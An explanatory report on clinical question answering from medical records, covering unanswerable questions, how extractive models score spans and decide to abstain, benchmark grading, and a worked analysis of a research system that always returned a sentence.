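# Forced answers in clinical reading comprehension: what goes wrong when a system must always answer from the medical record, and how to let it decline

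## Questions put to medical records, and what it means for one to have no answer

Clinical question answering is the use of software to answer a question about one patient from that patient's medical record. For example, a clinician asks why a man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the software searches his notes for the reason. In the form that researchers have studied most, called extractive question answering, the software copies a phrase or sentence from the notes. This method is weak when the notes do not contain the answer. Some systems cannot decline to answer, so they copy the closest match, and the clinician gets a line from the patient's own chart that does not answer her question.

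### What a record holds, and what clinicians want from it

An electronic health record contains free text and structured data. The free text includes the discharge summary that a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, progress notes, nursing notes and radiology reports. The structured data consists of database tables with a row for each laboratory result, prescription, diagnosis or admission. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024), in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 47 papers on answering questions from these records. Most work on the tables turns the question into a database query, while most work on the notes treats the task as reading comprehension, in which the system takes in a question and a note and returns a stretch of the note.

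Clinicians need help with this because they can't read the whole chart. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes available to emergency physicians at a large Wisconsin health system. The median visit had 5 in 2006, when the electronic record was introduced. By 2022 it had 359, or about 58,700 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Those counts leave out laboratory and radiology reports. An emergency physician often takes on three or more new patients an hour, so can spend only a few minutes on each chart.

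For *emrQA*, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) collected questions from physicians and reduced them to 680 templates. The most common were about test results (11%), medications for a problem (9%) and whether the patient had a given problem (8%), and many less common ones were about dosages, dates and causes. Lehman, Lialin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, came closer to practice by having ten medical experts read discharge summaries as if they were taking over the patient and write down whatever they wanted to know, whether or not the record could answer it. The experts produced 2,029 questions, many as short as "Maintenance medications?"

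### A short example

The following record is invented.

> Discharge summary, 14 March 2025. 67-year-old man admitted with fever and back pain. MRI showed a spinal abscess. Blood cultures grew *Staphylococcus aureus*. No history of injection drug use. Warfarin held for drainage, restarted 12 March. Vancomycin changed to cefazolin on day 3. Discharged to rehabilitation on cefazolin for six weeks.

The same man's record also has a discharge summary from 2021, with the line "started warfarin for atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots). His INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots, was 2.4 on the morning he left. This result is in the laboratory table but not in any note.

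Suppose a clinician asks which antibiotic the patient went home on. An extractive system should copy "cefazolin" from the March summary. The copied text is the span, the continuous piece of the note that serves as the answer. The question is answerable from the March summary because the summary contains the answer.

Now she asks why he takes warfarin. This is an unanswerable question if she has only the March summary. The summary mentions warfarin, but the reason it gives is for stopping the drug for a few days. Text that resembles an answer but concerns another drug, date, body part, person or event is called a near miss here, since researchers have no single name for it.

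A system that cannot decline will still answer, quite possibly with "Warfarin held for drainage". This is a forced answer, and also a false answer, which is any answer to an unanswerable question, whether or not the system could have declined. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that get an answer.

Abstention means giving no answer. It is the right response to the warfarin question when the system has only the March summary. Abstaining on the antibiotic question would be over-abstention, because the text answers that question. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that the system declines. If the system instead answered "vancomycin" to the antibiotic question, it would be making an ordinary extraction error, which means copying the wrong words from a text that contains the answer.

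Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, separate the decision about whether the report contains an answer from the decision about which span gives it. A system that gets the first decision wrong can either give the clinician an unsupported statement (a false answer) or withhold information that the report contains (an over-abstention), so that she has to read the full report to find it.

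Whether a question has an answer depends on which text the system was supposed to search. The warfarin question has no answer in the March summary but does have one elsewhere in the record. A system that declines it is right if it was supposed to search only the summary, but has over-abstained if it was supposed to search the whole record. Neither rate means much until someone states which text was used.

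### Four kinds of missing answer

People use "no answer" for at least four situations, and each calls for a different next step. The clinician or the system may need to search older notes, query the database tables, ask the patient, or find out what the question meant. The table shows a question for each situation, plus a fifth, about drug use, that does have an answer.

| Question about the patient | In the March summary | In the whole record |
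|---|---|---|
| Why does he take warfarin? | No answer | Atrial fibrillation, in the 2021 summary |
| What was his INR when he left? | No answer | 2.4, in the laboratory table only |
| Could he climb stairs before he fell ill? | No answer | No answer: nobody wrote it down |
| When did it start? | Unclear what "it" is | Still unclear: the fever, the warfarin or an antibiotic |
| Has he injected drugs? | "No history of injection drug use" | The same line |

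**The fact is in an earlier note.** This case is probably easy to underrate, because researchers usually label a question against a single document. Moon, He and colleagues (2023), in *Extractive Clinical Question-Answering With Multianswer and Multifocus Questions*, used 505 discharge summaries to build a dataset of questions about why a patient was on a drug. Where a summary listed a drug with no reason, such as mirtazapine (an antidepressant) at 15 mg, they marked the question unanswerable, as they did for 46,278 of 96,939 entries. The label is correct for the summary, but the doctor who first prescribed the mirtazapine may well have recorded the reason in a note that the dataset does not include. Lehman and colleagues searched beyond the summary that prompted each question, and 56% of the answers they recovered came from other documents: nursing notes, radiology and heart-tracing reports,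 and previous discharge summaries.

**The fact is only in the tables.** A physician on Lehman and colleagues' team judged where to look for the answers to 100 of their questions: the notes alone for 56%, the structured data alone for 20%, both for 21%, and sources outside the record for 3%. This is one physician's judgment on a small sample, and a laboratory value often appears in a note as well. Still, it suggests that a system confined to notes will regularly get questions best answered from a table. Conversely, a system that reads only tables has to decline questions about columns its database lacks, even if a nurse's note has the answer. The benchmark *SCARE* (2025), which tests systems that query record databases, includes questions of this kind about columns that a hospital database might plausibly have.

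**Nobody recorded the fact.** How well a patient managed at home before admission often goes unrecorded, although it matters a great deal for planning rehabilitation. For *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician checked 50 discharge summaries against 46 questions about what each summary documented. The clinician chose "Unclear" only 38 times (1.7% of all labels), and the question that caused the most doubt was about functional status before admission, which summaries rarely list separately. The two best-performing language models resolved the unclear cases in opposite directions. So even an expert reading the summary can't always tell whether a fact is missing or partly recorded.

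When a search finds nothing, software also cannot tell whether nobody recorded the fact or the search missed it. The system can report that it found nothing in the notes it searched, but it can report that the fact is not in the record only if it has reliably searched the whole record.

**The question is too vague.** "When did it start?" may be clear to a clinician looking at the word "fever", but a system that sees only the question has several possible answers and no way to choose between them. Lehman and colleagues recorded the text that prompted each question. In a sample of 100 questions, only 46% made sense by themselves, another 46% needed the prompting text, and 8% needed the whole sentence around it. For example, a reader looking at the word "hypothyroidism" asked "Maintenance medications?" Searching the record further will not help with a question like this until the system knows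 what the reader was looking at.

### A recorded negative is an answer

The record does answer the question "Has he injected drugs?", unlike the questions in these cases. Injecting drugs can lead to a spinal abscess, so the doctor asked about it and recorded "No history of injection drug use". A system should return that line. If it replies that it found no answer, it has over-abstained, and the clinician may repeat a question that a colleague has already settled.

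The opposite mistake is to treat a condition as absent because the record doesn't mention it. The March summary does not mention diabetes. That is perhaps weak evidence that the man doesn't have it, but answering "no diabetes" would be inventing a finding. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, distinguishes "No mention of hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) from "no hemoptysis". The remedy is to classify every finding as present, explicitly absent or unknown, and to keep the last two separate throughout.

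To see how often the difference matters, Vera Zúñiga applied five standard clinical calculators, most of which place a patient in a risk category, to 584 published case reports. Only 52% of the reports contained enough facts to settle the category, even though doctors write case reports with some care, for publication. For HEART, a score for chest pain, the figure was 13%. Treating every missing finding as normal, the convention in a common benchmark for such calculations, produced the correct category for 69% of the reports. These figures may not hold for ordinary hospital notes, which differ from case reports, or for single questions, which may need only one fact where a calculator needs several.

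### How the research task began

The first large clinical datasets appeared in 2018, and their question-answer pairs left out questions without answers. Pampari and colleagues filled their question templates with facts that experts had already marked in hospital notes for other projects. For example, "What is the dosage of |medication|?" became a question about nitroglycerin, with the annotated line as its answer. They left questions such as "How much does the patient smoke?" out of the question-answer pairs because no expert had marked a suitable fact. The remaining 53% of question types yielded 455,837 pairs. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), eleven medical students wrote 5,696 questions about 71 patients and supplied answers to 1,747. The review by Bardhan and colleagues lists this dataset as having 1,747 questions, with none unanswered.

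The best-known test of general reading comprehension, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), also guaranteed that each paragraph contained the answer to every question about it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pointed out that a model could therefore score well by picking the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the text supported it. The paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote these to look like ordinary questions and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the treaty's name, so a model gets credit only if it abstains.

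That made declining part of the general task, but clinical work followed rather slowly. Moon and colleagues used the SQuAD 2.0 format for their drug questions. Bardhan and colleagues, whose search ran to September 2023, compared 14 datasets on clinical notes. Only 4 of these contained questions without an answer.

### The same decision in current systems

Language models now do much of this work from inside the record system, and they usually compose a reply, whereas the older systems copied a span of text. Stanford's hospitals run one called ChatEHR, in which the clinician picks the data sources and a time range, then types a query. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) classed 42.3% of ChatEHR queries as question answering, and gives "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" as an example of record review. The system had more than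 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to records held in Epic, a widely used record system. The sample questions in OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) include whether there have been medication changes.

A model that finds no chemotherapy in a patient's record has to distinguish between several explanations. An oncologist may have written that the patient had none, the treatment may fall before the dates the clinician picked, or another hospital may have given it. Stanford's standing instructions address part of this problem by telling the model to abstain when the notes lack the answer, and to explain that the information is either absent from the data or possibly outside the chosen time range.

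Better models still misjudge whether a record contains the answer to a question. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on patients with a median of 400 notes each. The models rarely made things up, but even the best combination of model and search method missed about a fifth of the facts in the reference answers. Every question had at least one supporting fact in the record, so the benchmark did not test whether models give false answers when the record contains none. Sinha and McDonald tested this by giving thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about single radiology reports and an explicit option to decline. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models answered between 12% and 26% of the unanswerable questions and declined between 6% and 20% of the answerable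 ones.

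## How a model comes to return text that answers nothing

An extractive model scores positions in the text and copies out the span with the highest score. Some span always scores highest, even when the text contains no answer, so the model always returns something unless its designers add a way to decline. Even then, it declines only if "no answer" outscores the best span, which may look convincing.

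### How the model scores a span

Many extractive systems, including several for clinical notes, build on BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) adapted it to question answering. Their system joins the question and the text into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, including those in the question. From each list, the system computes a start score for how well an answer could begin at that token and an end score for how well one could end there.

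For a span from token *i* to token *j*, the score is

S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

Here Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the two tokens' lists, and S and E are lists that the model learns in training. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A span's score is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last. The system returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

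The table below gives invented scores for the line "Warfarin held for drainage, restarted 12 March" when the question is why the man in the invented record takes warfarin. Each word counts as one token, and the table omits the date, which scores far lower.

| Word | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| held | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| for | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| drainage | 1.8 | 3.0 |
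| restarted | −0.5 | −0.8 |

These five words make 15 possible spans. "Warfarin held for drainage" scores highest, at 2.1 + 3.0 = 5.1, ahead of "drainage" alone at 4.8. The procedure never checks whether the line gives a reason for taking the drug.

### Why a high probability is not evidence of support

Systems often turn these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Among the five words, "drainage" gets 93% of the probability of being the end of the answer. If we subtract 10 from all five end scores, "drainage" falls from 3.0 to −7.0 but still gets 93%, because the subtraction shrinks every result by the same factor and the division cancels it. The 93% only compares "drainage" with the other four words, so even if all five are bad places to end an answer, the least bad one can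 still get nearly all the probability.

Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, identified this problem in an earlier type of model that also adds start and end scores. They also suspected that training only on paragraphs with answers lets a model rely on shortcuts, such as picking any phrase of the right type. In one of their examples, a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, the model assigned more confidence to "1,160,000", an area in square miles from the wrong paragraph, than to the correct "1,100".

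Their experiments support this. They had models search whole Wikipedia articles paragraph by paragraph and return the most confident answer. The model with ordinary training began to lose accuracy once it searched more than two paragraphs. The best remedy was to compute the training softmax jointly over several paragraphs from the same document, so that training penalized a high score in the wrong paragraph. A model trained this way kept its accuracy as the number of paragraphs grew.

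That remedy makes scores comparable between paragraphs, which matters for long records. But it probably does little for questions that nothing in the record answers, because at least one paragraph in each training group contained an answer, and the probabilities across the spans still had to add up to one.

### Adding a no-answer option

To decline, the system must score "no answer" against the spans of text it could return. BERT places a special classification token, which is not part of the note, in front of every input. Devlin and colleagues treated an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at this token. Training on such questions teaches the model to give the token a high score when the text has no answer. A model trained only on answerable questions does not learn this, so letting it choose the token after training would achieve little.

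The no-answer score is the classification token's start score plus its end score. The system answers only if

best span's score − no-answer score > threshold

Suppose the classification token scores 2.6 and 2.9 on the warfarin question, which gives a no-answer score of 5.5. The difference is 5.1 − 5.5 = −0.4. For the question of which antibiotic the man went home on, suppose "cefazolin" scores 8.9 and the no-answer score is 3.2, a difference of 5.7.

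| Setting | Why does he take warfarin? | Which antibiotic did he go home on? |
|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | "Warfarin held for drainage" (forced, false) | "cefazolin" |
| Threshold of −1 | "Warfarin held for drainage" (false) | "cefazolin" |
| Threshold of 0 | Abstains | "cefazolin" |
| Threshold of 6 | Abstains | Abstains (over-abstention) |

Every row uses the same model, note and scores. Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best benchmark score on development data, but a hospital may want a different one.

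The difference between a span's score and the no-answer score is more informative than the probability over spans alone, because it includes the option of no answer. Adding 10 to every score no longer matters, since it raises both sides equally. Including the classification token lowers the share for "drainage" from 93% to 51%. But the model learned the no-answer score from examples, so the score may be unreliable for kinds of missing answer that the examples did not cover.

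A threshold copied from one system to another can have a quite different effect, because implementations differ. In *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, Vakulenko, Tu and colleagues (2020) added probabilities instead of raw scores and used no separate threshold. Their system abstained whenever the classification token ranked first. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) subtracts in the opposite order, so a high number there favours abstaining.

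### What happened when the tests included unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0 showed in 2018 that models with the option to decline still answered questions they should have declined. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined a sample of 100 of its questions labelled unanswerable and found that 21 swapped a name, number or date for another, 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. Seven were in fact answerable.

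The results are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets full marks and any answer gets zero. The strongest system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested was a version of Clark and Gardner's model. It scored 86% on the original SQuAD, where every question is answerable, and 66% on SQuAD 2.0, after training on each. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9%, the share of unanswerable questions in the test. A system that never abstained could have scored at most 51.1%, even if it answered every answerable question perfectly.

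The 66% system did have a no-answer option, with a threshold tuned for the test, so its false answers were not forced. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had identified. The models did much better on unanswerable questions that a program had generated by pairing questions with other paragraphs or swapping words according to rules. The best score on SQuAD 2.0's development questions was 15.4 points below the best score on either of those sets. A no-answer option that works on mismatched text may therefore fail when the text contains a plausible wrong answer, as patient notes often do.

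BERT reached 83.1% on SQuAD 2.0 later that year, 5.1 points above the previous best system. These scores are now old, but the scoring method is still in use.

### Long notes and overlapping windows

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and many notes are longer. Mahbub, Goethert and colleagues (2024), in *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes*, used the standard solution of splitting each note into overlapping windows. Their notes came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They reserved 20 tokens for the question, which left 492 for the note, and started a new window every 128 tokens, so most words fall in three or four windows. The average note in their data, at 1,013 words, makes at least six windows, and the longest in their tests, at 5,747 words, makes at least 43.

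The windows overlap because the edge of one can separate an answer from the words that explain it. *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that models predict an answer better when it is near the middle of a window, with context on both sides.

The system scores each window separately and then has to combine the results. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* follows BERT's method, which takes the highest span score and the lowest no-answer score from all the windows. There is some logic to the second choice. Most windows of a long note will lack the answer even when the note has it, so one window with a low no-answer score should be enough to keep the question open. But the two numbers can come from different windows. Suppose the March summary were long enough to need two:

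| | Best span's score | No-answer score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window with the warfarin line | 5.1 | 5.5 | −0.4 |
| Window about rehabilitation | 1.0 | 4.6 | −3.6 |
| Highest span, lowest no-answer | 5.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |

With a threshold of 0, the system would abstain on either window alone, but combining the windows produces a false answer. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (2019) instead ranks spans by the span's score minus the classification token's score. If the system computes that difference within each window, the best result here is −0.4, so it abstains.

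Comparing span scores between windows is risky because, as Clark and Gardner noted, ordinary training does not put them on the same scale. *Multi-passage BERT* (2019) raises the same concern and also computes one softmax over all passages. The simpler system it improves on merged identical answers from different passages by adding their scores. Clinical notes are often repetitive, so under that rule a nearly correct answer that appears in five notes could outscore a correct answer that appears in one.

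Longer notes also give the system more chances to produce a false answer. If each window had a 2% chance of producing one, independently of the others, six windows would produce at least one false answer 11% of the time, and 43 windows would do so 58% of the time. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real increase should be smaller.

The training data can make this worse. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* discards most of the windows without answers to balance the training set, but in use, nearly every window of a long note lacks the answer. The mismatch is milder in SQuAD 2.0, where unanswerable questions made up a third of the training set and half of the test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues suspected this was why tuning the threshold did slightly better than taking the option the model rated most probable.

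### Widening the span to a sentence

Some systems, such as the one by Lehman and colleagues, return the whole sentence around the best span, which mainly helps by providing context. Mahbub and colleagues cite a note that reads "denies any tobacco, etoh or ivdu", where the last two terms mean alcohol and intravenous drug use. A system that returned only "ivdu" would suggest the opposite of what the clinician wrote, but the full sentence includes "denies". In the warfarin example, if the model had picked only "drainage", returning the full sentence would add "held", and an attentive clinician could see that the line explains a pause in treatment.

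Returning whole sentences brings in extra text, some of it irrelevant. Mahbub and colleagues trimmed their reference answers for this reason, in one case cutting a line about a patient's home, smoking and drinking down to the part about injecting methamphetamine. Sentence boundaries are also unreliable in clinical notes, which contain lists, questionnaires and fragments. Splitting at full stops sometimes gave them a large block of text and sometimes only part of a fact.

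Widening the span does not make an unsupported answer supported. The model scores the original span, and the system then adds words without scoring the result. A full sentence that repeats the drug's name may well look more like an answer than one stray word, even though the evidence for it is the same.

### The same decision in a language model

A language model that writes its reply has no classification token to compare with a best span, so developers have to ask it to state whether the question can be answered. Sinha and McDonald instructed their thirteen models to return the exact words that answer the question, a true-or-false field for whether the report answers it, and a short rationale. They used only the field to decide whether a model had answered, so a reply that marked the question answerable but supplied no span still counted as an answer. Other systems let the model decline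 in ordinary prose, which is easier for a clinician to read but harder for software to act on, because a reply can hedge, or decline and then guess anyway.

A true-or-false field gives a developer no score on which to set a threshold, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect to setting one. Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones. Across all thirteen models, false answers fell by 55, but the models also declined 272 more questions that the report did answer. Where the models answered both before and after the change, the quality of the extracted text stayed almost the same. The example had made the models more likely to decline, much as a higher threshold would. This was one example on one dataset, so other examples might shift the balance differently.

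### Why grading can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading language models encourages false answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining even when *p* is tiny. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

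One proposal is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If "Warfarin held for drainage" has a 10% chance of being right, giving that answer earns 0.1 points on average under ordinary grading and loses 8 under this rule.

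The argument applies directly to reading tests in which every question has an answer, such as the original SQuAD and the first large clinical datasets, because abstaining on them never earns any marks. SQuAD 2.0 removes part of the incentive to guess by giving full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question. If there is a 60% chance that the text has no answer, abstaining scores 0.6 on average and giving a span scores at most 0.4. But a false answer and an abstention on an answerable question both score zero, although a clinic may consider one worse than the other.

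How far this explains the behaviour of real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two grading schemes and compare them. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Current models also do not always guess when they can. Those that Sinha and McDonald tested declined a fair number of questions that the reports did answer.

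*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers often train models on human preferences, and that people tend to prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both the grading argument and a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, though the proof is little help in predicting what a model will do with one discharge summary. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This suggests that models give some false answers despite having a usable signal of doubt.

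Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever the search does not produce a confident answer.

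## A worked case: a hospital-record system that always returned a sentence

In 2022 Lehman and colleagues built a system that searched a patient's notes and returned a sentence for every question, even when none looked likely to answer it. Medical experts then rated the sentences. The question writers did not have to check that the record could answer their questions, so the ratings give a rough idea of how often a clinician would get an irrelevant sentence, and how often the record held nothing better.

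### Questions written without an answer in mind

Lehman and colleagues wanted more natural questions than earlier datasets offered. In one such dataset, 75% of the questions shared key phrases with their answers, so the team suspected that even the doctors who wrote the questions had picked out the answers first.

The researchers' own ten experts ranged from senior medical students to practising doctors. The discharge summaries came from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified intensive-care records. The experts went line by line, with little guidance, and wrote down any question that might matter for the patient's future care, along with the words that prompted it (the "trigger"). They wrote 2,029 questions about 114 summaries, about 18 per summary.

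These questions look quite different from emrQA's and are shorter, averaging 4.4 tokens against 7.8. In a random sample of 100, only 22 fitted an emrQA template, and 17 of those fitted the two simplest templates, which are just the name of a problem or a test followed by a question mark. When two experts read the same summary, they hardly ever marked the same words as triggers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

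The system searched only the notes. Of the 100 questions that the team's physician had sorted by where to look for the answer, 23 required a source other than the notes, and another 21 required both the notes and another source.

### How the system chose its sentence

The system read the notes with ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further on MIMIC-III notes. Lehman and colleagues then trained it on emrQA to answer questions, and added unanswerable questions to the training data. emrQA has weaknesses as a source of realistic questions, which this report discusses later.

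They took the method for adding unanswerable questions from *Towards Generalizable Methods for Automating Risk Score Calculation* (Liang, Lehman and colleagues, 2022), which used ClinicalBERT to find the facts that go into two clinical risk scores. For every ordinary training question, Liang and colleagues added one unanswerable question drawn from a different note. Such examples probably teach a model little about near misses, because a randomly chosen note will seldom contain a plausible wrong answer.

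The risk-score results fit that explanation. Liang and colleagues attributed 93% of the model's false positives for stroke to a poor grasp of medical terms and a failure to use context to distinguish stroke from other conditions. For previous blood clots in the lungs or deep veins, only about one positive finding in 16 was correct. Much of that error came from a separate tool for detecting negation, which often counted a clot as real when a doctor had ruled it out or only considered it.

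With the trained model, the system handled each question as follows:

1. It joined the trigger and the question into one prompt, in the form "With respect to [trigger], [question]?"
2. It searched the rest of the discharge summary that had prompted the question.
3. If no span in the summary had a probability above a set threshold, it searched the patient's prior notes.
4. It took the span with the highest probability and widened it to the full sentence.
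5. It returned that sentence, even if every sentence was equally unlikely to be the answer.

*EHRNoteQA* (2024), a later benchmark, reproduces one of the experts' questions with part of its summary. The trigger "atrial fibrillation" and the question "Were interventions done?" are combined into the prompt "With respect to atrial fibrillation, were interventions done?" In the summary, a woman developed this irregular heartbeat on her second day in hospital, and her dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, then went from 25 mg to 50 mg. The system should return the sentence about the new dose. However, a few lines earlier the summary lists aspirin, heparin and several other drugs that she received before the irregular heartbeat began. Those are interventions too, so they are plausible but wrong answers to this question.

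Suppose the doctor had not recorded the new dose anywhere. Ideally, every span in the summary would score below the threshold, and the system would move on to the prior notes. If it found nothing there either, it would still have to return a sentence, and the list of earlier drugs would be a strong candidate.

The threshold therefore decided only whether to keep searching. Once the system had searched the prior notes, it did not compare the span it selected with any cut-off, so the model's training on unanswerable questions could not lead it to decline. By design, the false-answer rate was 100% for questions that the patient's notes do not answer, and the over-abstention rate was zero.

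Lehman and colleagues chose the threshold by hand after looking at questions and answers from a validation set. Neither their paper nor their code page gives its value, so it is hard to know how readily the system stopped using the summary.

### What the raters found

Two medical experts independently scored each question without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They first judged whether the question was understandable and whether the sentence that prompted it already answered it. They rated the answer only if the question passed both checks.

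For the experts' questions, the raters judged that 7.5% of the returned sentences answered the question fully and 15% partially. These categories do not overlap, because each rater chose one of "Fully", "Partial" and "No". "Partial" is a generous category, because Lehman and colleagues define it on the dataset's page to include answers that are merely related to the question, while "No" means the answer is completely unrelated.

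The paper does not state how many of the experts' questions the raters scored. The percentages in its results are all multiples of a quarter of a percent, allowing for rounding, which fits 400 ratings, or 200 questions with two raters each. If that is right, 30 ratings were "Fully" and 60 were "Partial". In another 56, the question failed one of the first two checks, so nobody judged the answer. Of the 344 ratings that did judge an answer, 9% were full, 17% partial and 74% unrelated.

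Full and partial answers together make up 22.5% of all ratings and 26% of the judged answers, which probably explains why Zewe (2022), in the MIT news article *Teaching AI to ask clinical questions*, put the share of answers recovered at about 25%. A reader could easily take this to mean that the system answered a quarter of the questions, when two-thirds of those answers were partial or merely related.

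The system did somewhat better on questions that a language model, BART, wrote from the same kind of trigger. By the same calculation, 36% of the judged answers to BART's questions were at least partial, compared with 26% for the experts' questions. The comparison is not exact, because BART wrote more questions that the triggering sentence already answered, and the raters excluded those. Still, it suggests that machine-written questions can make an answering system look better than it would on questions from real clinicians.

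Lehman and colleagues then checked whether the record held an answer to 50 of the experts' questions for which the raters had rejected the system's answer. It did for 18 of them (36%).

### What a clinician asking 100 questions would see

A clinician who put 100 such questions to this system would get 100 sentences. Applying the 36% to all the unrelated answers gives roughly this picture:

| What the returned sentence was | Questions out of 100 |
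|---|---|
| A full answer | 7 or 8 |
| A partial answer, or a related sentence | 15 |
| Unrelated, although the record held an answer | About 23 |
| Unrelated, and the record held no answer | About 41 |
| Not judged, because the question was unclear or already answered | 14 |

If the clinician asked only clear questions that she couldn't answer from the line in front of her, about three in four of the sentences the system returned would be unrelated to her questions.

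The split between 23 and 41 is the least certain part of the table. Only 50 questions were checked, so the share that had an answer could be anywhere from about 24% to 50% from sampling error alone. That would put between 15 and 32 of the 100 questions in the third row and between 32 and 48 in the fourth. The check may also have missed some answers, since it is hard to establish that a long record does not contain something. Any missed answers would move questions from the fourth row to the third.

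The share of full answers is uncertain too. If the raters scored 200 questions, sampling error gives a range of about 5% to 12%. The raters also often disagreed about whether an answer was good enough, with a kappa of 0.47, which Lehman and colleagues call moderate agreement. Stricter or more lenient raters could have moved a fair number of sentences between "Partial" and the categories on either side. But only very large errors would change the broad result that most of the sentences did not help.

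### Missing an answer and supplying a false one

The third and fourth rows would look the same to the clinician, because in both cases she gets an unrelated sentence from the patient's notes. But they are different failures and need different remedies.

In the third row, the record has an answer but the system returned something else. A better model would find some of these answers. Any model that reads only notes may be unable to find others, because Lehman and colleagues counted answers anywhere in the electronic record, which could include the database tables.

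The 41 questions in the fourth row had no answer in the record, so even a perfect model would return an unrelated sentence for each one if the system had no way to decline. Adding a way to decline could remove many of these false answers, but it would not find any of the 23 missing answers. It could also withhold some of the 22 or so useful sentences if the model gave them low scores.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. On these estimates, the larger group of failures came from the rule that the system must always answer, but someone who knew only that 22.5% of the ratings were favourable might reasonably conclude that it needed a stronger model.

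### A research baseline

Lehman and colleagues mainly wanted to collect realistic questions and train models to write more of them. They described their answering system as a baseline for others to improve on, and it was not a clinical product. The experts' questions came without reference answers, so the researchers could not train the system on them. The raters judged its output on de-identified records, not on patients in their care. Zewe reported that the team still aimed to build a model that answers doctors' questions automatically, and quoted Lehman calling the low recovery rate "really concerning".

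Always returning a sentence is also easier to defend in a study than on a ward, because it gives the raters something to judge for every question and shows the model's best guess, however poor. But in the same paper, Lehman and colleagues wrote that a question-answering system should be able to identify unanswerable questions, and they suggested using such questions to train and calibrate future systems.

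### A forced choice in a 2026 system

Developers still write similar rules into systems based on much stronger models. An example comes from ArchEHR-QA (2026), a competition organized by researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, in which teams build systems to answer patients' questions from excerpts of their hospital notes. In one of its four tasks, the system receives a clinician's answer and must link each sentence of the answer to the note sentences that support it.

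Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to link answer sentences to supporting sentences in the clinical notes. Under their starting prompt, the model must link sentences only where the support is direct, but must also give every answer sentence at least one link. If no note sentence gives direct support, the model must "choose the closest note sentence" and assign it a confidence between 0.10 and 0.30. An automatic tool then refined the prompt, so the final wording may differ.

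This forces the system to choose evidence, not to answer a clinician's question, and Majeedi and colleagues gave it several chances to undo that choice. They use a second prompt to have the model remove indirect links, and a third to have it check each remaining link again. The system runs this sequence several times and keeps a link only if it appears in at least half of the runs with an average confidence of 0.9 or more. A forced link whose score stayed low would therefore be dropped. In the final results, 84% of the system's links were correct, and it found 74% of the links in the reference data.

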